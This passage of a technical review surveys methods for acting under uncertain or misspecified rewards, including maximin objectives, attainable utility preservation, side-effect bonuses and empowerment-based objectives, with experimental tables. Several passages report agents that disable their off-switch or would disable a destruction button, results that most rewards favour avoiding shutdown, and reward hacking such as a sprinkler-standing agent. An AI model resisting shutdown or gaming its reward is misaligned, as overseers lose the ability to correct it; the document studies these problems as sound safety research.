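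4. Change the policy to raise that lowest return, and repeat.

The family is infinite, so searching it in step 3 looks hopeless, but the worst reward has an exact formula. Let L(s, a) be the new policy's visit frequency for a state-action pair divided by the reference policy's, with each policy's frequencies scaled to add up to 1. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward per step. In these units, the worst reward is

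R*(s, a) = r × R̃(s, a) − k × [L(s, a) − 1 − P × R̃(s, a)],

where R̃ is the rescaled proxy and k is a positive number that keeps the standard deviation at 1. The adversary has to respect the proxy to the extent that r demands. It uses the rest of its freedom to lower the reward for whatever the agent does unusually often, apart from the part of the change that the proxy itself explains.

Substituting this reward into the return gives the quantity that the agent maximises:

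r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of L(s, a) over the new policy's visits, minus 1, and it is 0 if the two policies behave identically.

Suppose a robot's reference policy divides its time equally between sweeping, dusting, ironing and polishing. The proxy gives 1 for sweeping or dusting and −1 for ironing or polishing, and r is 0.8. A robot that splits its time between sweeping and dusting has P = 1 and χ² = 1, so its worst-case return is 0.8. A robot that only sweeps also has P = 1, but its return depends entirely on one of the two chores that the proxy rewards. Its χ² is 3, so its worst-case return is 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05. The worst reward for that robot gives −0.05 for sweeping, 1.65 for dusting and −0.8 each for ironing and polishing.

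The reference policy itself scores 0 on every member of the family. The worst-case return is therefore also a lower bound on how much the policy improves on the reference policy by the true reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward. The bound holds under two conditions:

- The true reward belongs to the family, which means that r is right.
- The new policy never does anything that the reference policy has no chance of doing. Outside that range the correlation says nothing, and the adversary can make the reward as low as it likes.

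ORPO's bound holds under the same conditions, but it can be looser because its penalty leaves out the P² term. For the robot that sweeps and dusts, it guarantees an improvement of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

### What happened in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. Two are the traffic and insulin environments. In the third, an agent sets lockdown levels during a pandemic, and the proxy omits political costs. In the fourth, an agent waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. In the fifth, a language model trains on scores from a small reward model, and a much larger reward model provides the "true" reward.

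The table gives the measured true reward, then the worst-case return in standard deviations. Insulin rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | Maximin | ORPO, worst case | Maximin, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63.3 |
| Insulin | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.71 |
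| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maximin had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, by a huge margin in two of them. It beat ORPO on the true reward in two environments and lost in three. It also beat the reference policy every time, whereas ORPO did worse than that policy in the pandemic environment. A designer who uses maximin gives up some reward in the likely case to protect against unlikely ones. The comparison of true rewards slightly favours ORPO because its penalty was tuned using the true reward, while Liu and colleagues chose r from worst-case returns alone.

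The worst cases are all still negative. An agent that copied the reference policy would have a worst case of 0, so training did not find the best policy for the maximin objective. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any of these five maximin agents improves on the reference policy, although all of them did.

One likely reason is that the agent must estimate L(s, a), the ratio of visit frequencies, with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. This is hardest in rare situations, where the ratio matters most. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO barely trained this network. Training it longer improved ORPO's worst case in traffic from −19,600 to −13,500, but lowered its true reward from −666 to −799. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, the network never identified any situation as new to the reference policy, but it may have failed to detect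 such situations.

### Why the agent stays near known behaviour

An agent trained this way guards against infinitely many reward functions by optimising one proxy with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. The candidate rewards all give the reference policy the same score, and they disagree more as the agent departs from it. The protection comes from keeping the agent close to behaviour whose value the designer already roughly knows.

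Guarding against the worst candidate gives up more performance when the better policies are further from the reference policy. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, an agent trained with the visit penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, where the maximum is what an agent trained on the true reward achieves. In the pandemic task it achieved about 11 per cent, probably because good lockdown policies look very different from the reference policy. The method also needs a reference policy that is already safe, because it works by keeping the agent close to that policy.

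Researchers had already found links between penalties and worst-case rewards. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives an agent a bonus for choosing its actions unpredictably, originally for other purposes such as exploration. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the reward plus this bonus equals the agent's worst-case return over a family of rewards that are not too much lower than the training reward. An adversary chooses from this family after seeing the agent's policy.

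For example, suppose two actions earn the same reward, and the family is just small enough that the adversary can't reduce the average reward of an agent that picks between them at random. If the agent almost always takes the same action, the adversary can lower the reward for that action and reduce the agent's average reward by up to about 0.69 per step. The bonus is therefore equivalent to a penalty for departing from random behaviour. This gives some protection against a slightly wrong reward, but staying close to random behaviour is a bad idea when some actions are dangerous. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the bonus must be fairly large to make the agent robust, and they do not claim that it is the best method available.

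*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) extended the idea to a broad class of penalties, showing that the best policy under such a penalty is also best for some worst-case reward. Work in 2024 extended it to games with several agents. Most of these results cover families in which the adversary can lower the reward in each state separately. In a correlated family, a change in one state limits what the adversary can do in others, so Liu and colleagues had to find a new solution.

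### When the family contains opposites

Maximin becomes much less useful when candidates directly oppose each other. Suppose the designer adds a fourth candidate, the negative of candidate 2, to the earlier table.

| Plan | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −10 | 12 | 12 | −12 | −12 | 20 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 8 |
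| N | 10 | −3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 15 |

The agent now picks N. It gives up 7 points on each of candidates 2 and 3 to improve its worst score from −4 to −3, and it would do the same even if candidate 4 were almost certainly wrong. Minimax regret still picks Y, and so does CVaR with equal weights and a tail of one half. Even plain averaging picks Y, because candidates 2 and 4 cancel out.

Randomising doesn't fix the problem with maximin. An agent that takes Y with probability 3/7 and N otherwise has an expected score of 0 on both candidates 2 and 4. No policy can have an expected score above 0 on the worse of the two, because any gain on one is a loss on the other.

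Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for regret. To compare candidates on different scales, Turner uses proportional regret:

(best possible return − the policy's return) / (best possible return − worst possible return).

Proportional regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Reversing a reward function swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy's proportional regrets on a reward and its negative add up to 1, and at least one of them must be a half or more. For example, if those three plans are the only ones, Y has a proportional regret of 8/15 on candidate 2 and 7/15 on candidate 4. So if a family contains both a reward and its negative, every policy has a worst-case proportional regret of at least a half, provided that the agent's choices affect that reward. A family that allows every assignment of rewards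 within some range contains such a pair.

The result limits what caution can achieve, but it doesn't make all policies equally bad, because X has a proportional regret of 1 on candidate 4. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had already proved a similar limit. If nothing limits how the reward an agent observes can be wrong, that reward is no evidence about the true one, and no policy can reduce the worst-case regret below half of its maximum. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applied this to an agent that watches people to learn what they want. If nothing limits how irrational the people might be, any behaviour fits any reward function, so the agent cannot limit its possible losses either.

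These limits apply to an agent that never finds out which reward is right. Turner also considers an agent that a supervisor can correct after t steps. If the agent can always return to where it started within k steps, its worst-case proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), even if the family contains every reward function. With γ = 0.99, this is about 10 per cent when t + k is 10, and 63 per cent when it is 100. The bound assumes that the supervisor can give the agent the best policy for the true reward, and that the agent does not resist correction. It does not hold if the agent has to make an irreversible choice before it is corrected.

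### Keeping the family small enough

A designer who wants to use maximin must therefore exclude some rewards in advance, and can do so by requiring every reward to correlate positively with the proxy. If a reward has a correlation of 0.4 with the proxy, its negative has a correlation of −0.4, so the two can't both be in the family. As the required correlation r falls towards zero, the remaining rewards have less in common. At r = 0, the family can again include both a reward and its negative, so the best guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is zero, which the agent can get by copying that policy.

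Another approach starts with an estimate of the true reward and includes every reward function within a fixed distance of it as a candidate. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* and prove that their training method converges under certain assumptions. They also show that training with safety limits is a special case, in which the adversary chooses how heavily to penalise each limit that the agent breaks. But Laidlaw and colleagues object to assuming that a proxy is off by at most some constant in every state, because in realistic cases of reward hacking the error in a few states can be enormous. A constant large enough to cover those states would let the adversary distort the reward just as much everywhere else.

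Knowing what the reward depends on can narrow the family further. In a second version of their method, Liu and colleagues considered only non-negative weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. On the true reward, the resulting agent scored −675 in traffic, almost as well as ORPO, and −9.90 in the pandemic, better than any other method they tested. Its worst-case return over the narrower family was also positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, so here the guarantee was of some use. A designer can also use the weights in the worst-case reward to see which part of the proxy needs attention. In traffic, the distance between cars got the largest weight.

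The narrower family did not contain the true rewards, which depended on commuting time and political cost, so the agent's guarantee did not cover them. When Liu and colleagues included those features in the test, the worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

Choosing r poses the same problem, but with only one number to set. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of four environments, and the trained agent beat the reference policy in only 13 of the 36 cases. In the traffic environment, it succeeded only at 0.3 and 0.4. If r is too high, the agent relies too much on the proxy. If r is too low, the agent should stay close to the reference policy, but in practice it often did far worse than that policy, another sign that the training was not finding the best policy. Choosing r by the worst-case return picked a successful value each time.

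Liu and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with an unknown r. The first, which they have not tested, is to apply minimax regret to r itself, which limits how far the agent can fall behind what it could have guaranteed had it known r. The second is to have people judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour by the true reward, and calculate the correlation. If a hundred independent judgements gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent range would be about 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious designer could use the lower figure.

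A sample drawn from the reference policy can only contain things that policy does. Records of ordinary driving include almost no cars parked across an on-ramp, so the designer could not learn how bad that is from even a very precise estimate of r. The agent has to avoid such situations altogether, which it can do only if it recognises that they are new.

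## Can an agent protect objectives that nobody has written down?

The rules described so far score an agent on how well its behaviour satisfies each candidate reward function. Another approach scores it on how well it could still satisfy them later. The agent pursues one written reward but is penalised for changing how much it could achieve under many others. It never has to pursue those other rewards, so a designer can choose them loosely or even generate them at random.

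### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct the mistakes they notice. Correcting the reward solves the problem if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but it can't undo the damage if the robot breaks expensive equipment.

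Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), has the agent maximise

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the written reward. Both sums run over a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the true reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for that reward. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The lower sum normalises the penalty, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

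Suppose a robot can stand in nine places in a room and a vase is either intact or broken, which makes 18 states. Each auxiliary reward gives every state a random number between 0 and 1. While the vase is intact, the robot can go to the best of the 18 states and stay there. The highest of 18 random numbers averages about 0.947. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only nine states, and the highest of nine random numbers averages 0.9. Breaking the vase removes about 5 per cent of what the robot could achieve under a typical auxiliary reward. With λ at 0.67, the value in most of the experiments, the penalty is about 0.034.

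Going round the vase takes two extra steps. At a discount factor of 0.996, delaying a task reward of 1 by two steps reduces its value by 0.008. Each move also changes the Q-values slightly, because it brings some states nearer and takes others further away. But the robot can undo a move in one step, so the penalty for each move is at most about 0.003. Together, the delay and the penalties for the two extra moves reduce the robot's total reward by less than 0.014, so it takes the detour even though nobody specified that vases matter.

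Turner and colleagues tried the method in five gridworlds:

- A crate blocks the way, and the quickest push wedges it in a corner for good.
- A person paces across the agent's path, and bumping into them removes them from the grid.
- The agent will soon be switched off unless it disables the off-switch.
- The agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and should not put it back afterwards.
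- A pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not stop it.

The AUP agent, with 30 random auxiliary rewards, passed all five tests. An ordinary agent wedged the crate, hit the person and disabled the switch. Five random rewards were enough to pass the crate test.

The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and compared outcomes nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the off-switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch, so the returns differed by only 1 unit. The difference between disabling the switch and being switched off would have been 250 units.

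### Why random rewards can stand in for human ones

Five random rewards were enough to protect the crate. A designer would have needed a vast number if the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, so the result suggests that these abilities are correlated. Damaged equipment, for instance, hinders every goal that requires it.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a bound that helps to explain this. If an agent can go from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, the best returns available from the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) under any reward function with values between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, the bound is 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step and about 10 for one that takes ten steps to undo. For a permanent change, the difference can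 be as much as 250. The penalty is therefore small for changes that are easy to reverse, whichever auxiliary rewards the designer picks.

But irreversible changes and harmful changes are not the same. With random rewards, the penalty for permanently removing a stain is as large as the penalty for breaking a vase. The agent receives almost no penalty for a harm that leaves its options unchanged, such as causing someone brief pain. The agent in the gridworld avoided the pacing person because a collision would have removed that person permanently.

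### One auxiliary reward in a larger world

The same 2020 study used SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earned points for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Damage to green cells counted as a side effect but did not affect the task reward.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the agent to learn a separate random number for each. The researchers used a different procedure:

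1. Let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and record what it sees.
2. Train a network to compress each observation into a single number, and use this number as the only auxiliary reward.
3. Train a second network for a million steps to estimate the return the agent could achieve under that reward.
4. Train the agent on its task for 3.9 million steps, gradually raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

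The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The AUP penalty seems to have helped the agent learn two of the tasks, perhaps by steering it away from useless behaviour. A simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state prevented more damage than AUP in two tasks but also reduced the task reward. When new cells kept appearing by themselves, the agent with the simpler penalty usually received no reward.

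The auxiliary reward was less arbitrary than "randomly generated" suggests, because the network had learned a feature that varies in the game. When Turner and colleagues used a random weighting of the screen instead, side effects fell by 48 per cent in the task with new cells but only slightly, if at all, in the others. Four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked worse than one, whereas in the gridworlds more had been better. The researchers could not explain this, but auxiliary rewards built from more numbers were harder to learn, so poor Q-value estimates may be part of the reason.

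The main comparison also trained and tested the agents on the same eight levels. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty.

### Staying able to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reach a similar method by a different route. They suppose that someone will give the agent another task in the same place once it has finished, and pay it a bonus for being ready:

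bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), summed over possible future tasks.

Each future task i is to reach one particular state, and every task has the same probability, F(i). Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to reach that state from s, and 0 if it can't. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that, and β sets how much future tasks count. An agent that breaks a vase loses the bonus for every task that needs an intact vase, such as putting flowers in it.

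This bonus has an unwelcome effect in a sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who will eat it. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer do any task involving sushi, so it takes the dish off the belt to protect its bonus.

The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The agent now gets credit for a future task only if both could complete it, and how much depends on the slower of the two. If only the real agent could reach a state with uneaten sushi, it gets no credit for that task, so taking the sushi gains it nothing. Breaking a vase still loses credit, because the imaginary agent's vase is intact. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, an agent with no other reward can never do better than follow the baseline.

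They compared this with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The table shows how many times per episode, on average, each agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box in the way | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
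| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The last row matters most for larger problems, because the exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. With that many boxes, the estimated version caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without a bonus.

### When the task itself requires change

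The columns with boxes cover tasks that the agent cannot finish without changing something permanently. It has to move the box, and it cannot then get back to its exact starting state. It loses the bonus for being able to return however it moves the box, so it takes the quickest route, which leaves the box stuck in a corner. Similarly, a cook has to break eggs to make an omelette, and if breaking one egg loses the whole bonus, the cook has no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. Under the future-task bonus, a fire rules out many more tasks than broken eggs do, so the agent still has a reason to be careful.

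Designers can set the strength of either method without knowing the true reward. Krakovna and colleagues used the largest β that still let the agent complete its task. For AUP, a designer can start with a λ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. This works well when the task needs only small changes. If the task is to demolish a building, a penalty weak enough to permit the demolition also permits much smaller-scale damage that saves time.

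*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the AUP penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the Q-values with scores from several overseers and adjusts λ during use to keep the rate of violations near a chosen target.

The choice of baseline is harder. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment, while the future-task method compares it with having done nothing since the start. Each choice goes wrong in a case that the other handles:

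- An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and unless it shuts the door the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so a comparison from the present gives the agent no reason to shut it. A comparison from the start does, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.
- An agent rescues a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. If it had done nothing since the start, the vase would have broken, so the rescued vase counts as a change. In the gridworld test, AUP agents with this baseline collected their reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

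Doing nothing may also be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to future work.

### Acting before the objective is known

An agent that averages its candidate rewards maximises their mean, although keeping options open seems like a natural response to uncertainty about the reward. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) explain the difference between these two behaviours by adding a moment at which somebody tells the agent the true reward.

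In their model, the true reward comes from a known probability distribution. The agent learns it at some later step, which its own actions don't affect, and then does its best by it. They prove that the value of the agent's earlier behaviour is the sum of two parts:

- the average reward, over all the candidates, that the agent collects before it learns the truth
- its average ability, from wherever it has ended up, to pursue whichever reward turns out to be true.

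Suppose the owner of a vase is equally likely to want it intact or broken, and the true reward is 1 for every step on which the vase is as the owner wishes. Until the agent learns which the owner wants, an intact vase and a broken one are both worth 0.5 a step on average, so an agent that maximises the average reward has no reason to avoid breaking the vase. But an agent that will learn the owner's wish does better to keep the vase intact, because it can then satisfy either wish and earn 1 a step. If it has already broken the vase and can't repair it, it will earn either 1 or 0 a step, with equal probability. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, keeping the vase intact is worth about 45 points more if the agent learns the wish after 10 steps, but only about 0.002 more if it learns after 1,000. An agent that never learns the wish can only maximise the average reward, so it gains nothing by keeping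 the vase intact.

If the chance of learning the truth is the same at every step, p, the agent should act as though its reward were

(1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average of the best returns available from s),

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Krakovna and colleagues' original bonus is roughly the special case in which every candidate rewards a single state. But nobody has derived AUP from this model, and Turner and colleagues concede that choosing its baseline and its measure of change is still "more of an art than a science".

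They also used the model to test AUP in the gridworlds with the crate and the pacing person. Each agent acted for 10 steps and then pursued a true reward it had not seen. Over 1,000 random true rewards, the AUP agent beat an ordinary agent 78 per cent of the time in the crate world but only 49 per cent in the world with the pacing person. The researchers are unsure why the results differ. The second result suggests that preserving some random objectives does not reliably preserve others, even in a tiny world.

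AUP outscored the ordinary agent by 472 and 495 points on the reward the designers had in mind, which was to reach the goal without the side effect. On the exact opposite of that reward, it scored only 2 and 20 points lower. Opposite candidate rewards are a problem for maximin, but an agent that expects to learn which one is right only has to remain able to pursue either.

### Does this favour an agent that keeps power?

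In that model, the agent's ability to pursue many rewards is a measure of its own power, so under the theorem it should gain power as well as avoid damage. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing the world with people might then stop them from correcting it. Turner also proved that, in a broad range of environments, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. Random rewards are useful for detecting damage because so many of them lose value when options disappear, and for the same reason most of them favour an agent that stays switched on.

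AUP partly counters this by penalising gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing under any auxiliary reward, so disabling the switch would greatly increase its ability. In the gridworld test, a version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the full version did not. This depends on the agent looking far enough ahead, as the failure of the version without a model showed. Turner doesn't present AUP as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

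The agent's abilities can also stay the same while people's abilities shrink. For example, a robot that locks a door and keeps the key can still go anywhere, but everyone else is locked out.

### Counting what others can still achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore count the returns that others can expect. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an extra

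γ × α × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

Each V is one possibility for how well others could do from that state, P(V) is its probability, and α is a "caring coefficient". A more cautious variant uses only the lowest V. Another gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start, so the agent has a reason to avoid harming them but not to help them.

In one experiment, two agents each needed the only key to a factory. They acted at the same time, so the first agent received α times the second agent's reward as they went along. With α below 1/90, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second was stuck and scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it whenever α was higher than 1/90. With α above 1, it let the second agent use the key first, which moved 8 points from the first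 agent to the second and left their total at −58.

An agent that cares about one party can harm another. In a second gridworld, an agent gave ten times as much weight to a garden owner's interests as to its own. The garden lay on the shortest path, so the agent gave up 50 points to put up a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

This approach loses some of the appeal of random rewards because somebody has to supply a realistic distribution of what others want and can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave that problem open. They also note that the agent may have an incentive never to finish, because the basic version counts effects on others only at the end.

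### Objectives built on human empowerment

Some researchers have tried to protect people's abilities without listing what those people want. Their methods often use empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actions carry about the later state of the world. If every action leads to the same result, a person's empowerment is zero.

Raising one person's empowerment can lower another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. The assistant could move boxes, which sometimes blocked the way. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how the researchers set its objective. Yang and colleagues argue that AUP and measures of which states remain reachable could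 miss this loss, because a state may remain reachable even when the bystander has no say in whether it comes about.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that covers everyone and counts the goals each person could achieve. The robot has no beliefs about which goals people actually have, but it needs a model of how they would act if they had each one. For each possible goal g, it estimates C(g), the probability that the person would achieve it, discounted for delay. The person's power is

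I = log₂ Σ C(g)², summed over all possible goals.

Squaring gives more weight to goals that people can achieve reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

The robot then combines each person's power, I, into a single score, −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where ξ controls how strongly it protects the least powerful. At ξ = 2, if four people have 1 bit of power each, no gain for three of them can make up for taking away the fourth person's only bit. This rule balances people's power in the way the concave curves balance candidate rewards. Because the measure is bound to leave out some aspects of power, the robot favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one.

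Heitzig and Potham worked out what such a robot would do in several small mathematical models. If a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, the robot might ask for confirmation once before obeying. It would avoid offering so many options that people choose badly. It would also make binding promises about its behaviour, since people can achieve more when they know what it will do. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), builds in the incentive to make such promises by assuming that people expect the worst action the robot has not ruled out.

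Some other predictions are less reassuring. The robot would usually let people pause it, but in most cases it would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. Research it did on people's behalf might increase its own power more than theirs if it alone could understand the results.

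Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the objective with real people or in a large environment, and they call for independent attempts to break it. They are particularly concerned about errors in the robot's model of the world. A robot that overestimates what people can do would calculate that it had empowered them when it had not.

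## Can training make a policy reflect uncertainty about its reward?

An agent that maximises the average of its candidate reward functions can settle on one fixed behaviour, however unsure its designers were about the reward. Researchers have tried two ways of building that uncertainty into the policy. One gives the policy a description of the reward as an extra input, so a single network can behave differently for each candidate. The other trains the policy to choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the candidates' weights.

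### A policy that takes the reward as an input

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, worked with simulated robots whose rewards combine several components, such as forward speed and the effort the motors use. The designers' own choice of weights for these components is the nominal reward. Training has three steps:

1. The agent acts on the nominal description only, and stores each step together with the value of every component.
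2. For each stored step, the training program picks a description. Half the time it picks the nominal one. Otherwise it multiplies each nominal weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4.
3. The program recalculates the reward from the stored components and updates the policy, which receives the chosen description alongside the robot's state.

The agent therefore learns about many rewards from experience it gathered under one. Across 23 simulated control tasks, this improved its performance even on the nominal reward. In a variant where the alternatives were different objectives for the same robot, the researchers could make the robot run at another speed, stand at another height or use less effort by changing only the description. The agent did this about as well as one that had gathered experience under every reward. Switching between quite different humanoid tasks was harder. On the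 best pairs of tasks, the agent reached up to 40 per cent of optimal performance without further training, and up to 90 per cent after 250,000 more steps.

Performance fell by up to 40 per cent when Nauman and colleagues trained on the same mixture of rewards but left out the description of the reward. Without information about which reward applies, a policy can only learn to maximise the average of the rewards.

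If the policy is given a wrong description of the reward, it pursues the wrong reward just as an ordinary agent would. Nauman and colleagues present their method as a response to misspecified rewards, but in their tests they gave the policy the description of the reward they scored it on. The method helps once somebody notices the wrong description, because they can correct it instead of training a new agent.

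Even then, all the agent's experience comes from behaviour that served the nominal reward. If the designers of the boat agent had made points the nominal reward, the agent would have spent much of its training circling the lagoon. It would have seen little of the rest of the course, so changing the description so that it rewarded distance might not have produced good racing. Nauman and colleagues give a similar warning about any objective that needs states the nominal policy rarely visits or actions it rarely takes.

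A policy may also learn to ignore the description of its reward. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find routes through mazes, with separate rewards for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. One version received the weights of the four rewards as an input. Its best of three answers scored 0.205 on average, whether it was given the weights used for scoring or random ones. The best of six scored no higher, because the answers hardly varied. A model trained on fixed weights, with no description, scored 0.432.

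Someone still has to choose which description to supply. A designer who thinks one candidate is 80 per cent likely and the other 20 per cent could pick a description at random for each task with those probabilities. The second approach can produce much the same behaviour without any description.

### Rewarding the best of several draws

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, call their method ROSA, short for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions. They developed it for settings where the policy acts once, as when a language model answers a prompt. The main version scores the policy as follows:

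1. Draw n actions independently from the policy.
2. Score every action under each candidate reward function.
3. For each candidate, keep only the highest of the n scores.
4. Average these highest scores, using the candidates' weights.

The policy learns to maximise the expected result,

J(π) = E[Σ wᵢ × max(Rᵢ(Y₁), ..., Rᵢ(Yₙ))],

where Y₁ to Yₙ are the actions and wᵢ is the weight of candidate Rᵢ.

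Each action earns credit equal to how much the result would fall without it. Suppose a model gives four answers, of which two satisfy candidate 1, one satisfies candidate 2 and one satisfies neither. Removing either of the first two changes nothing, because the other remains, so neither earns credit. The answer that satisfies candidate 2 earns credit equal to that candidate's whole weight.

This explains why the best policy can be random. A policy that always takes the same action gets n copies of it, so the extra draws add nothing. If the candidates favour different actions, a policy that varies its choice is more likely to draw a good action for each of them. The method needs both several draws and several candidates. If there is only one reward function, always taking the best action is still optimal, however many draws there are. The objective is the ordinary weighted average when there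 is only one draw.

The bonus in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also makes a policy random, but it gives some probability to every action, including those no candidate favours. GX-Chen and colleagues compared this method with ROSA on six reward functions that agreed in some situations and conflicted in others. With a small bonus, the maximum-entropy policy chose only actions favoured by the candidates with the most weight. With a large bonus, it often took actions that none of the six ranked best. The ROSA policy spread its choices across the actions the candidates favoured, roughly in proportion to each candidate's weight.

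### Candidates with unequal weights

Suppose two candidates have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and each gives 1 for its own favourite action and 0 for anything else. If the policy takes the first action with probability p and the second otherwise, the chance that at least one of n draws satisfies candidate 1 is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For candidate 2 it is 1 − pⁿ. The policy therefore maximises

0.8 × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + 0.2 × [1 − pⁿ].

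At the maximum, a tiny change in p makes no difference, so 0.8 × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ must equal 0.2 × pⁿ⁻¹. Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = 4^(1/(n − 1)).

With two draws the ratio is 4, so p is 0.8. With four draws the ratio is the cube root of 4, about 1.59, so p is about 0.61. With many draws p approaches one half, because a few draws will almost certainly satisfy candidate 1 and the rest are more useful for candidate 2.

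A policy that always takes the first action satisfies the right candidate with probability 0.8. With the ROSA policy, at least one draw satisfies it with probability 0.84 for two draws and 0.95 for four.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove a general formula for any number of candidates of this kind. The best policy takes candidate i's favourite action with probability

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) × wᵢ^(−1/(n − 1)) / Σ wⱼ^(−1/(n − 1)).

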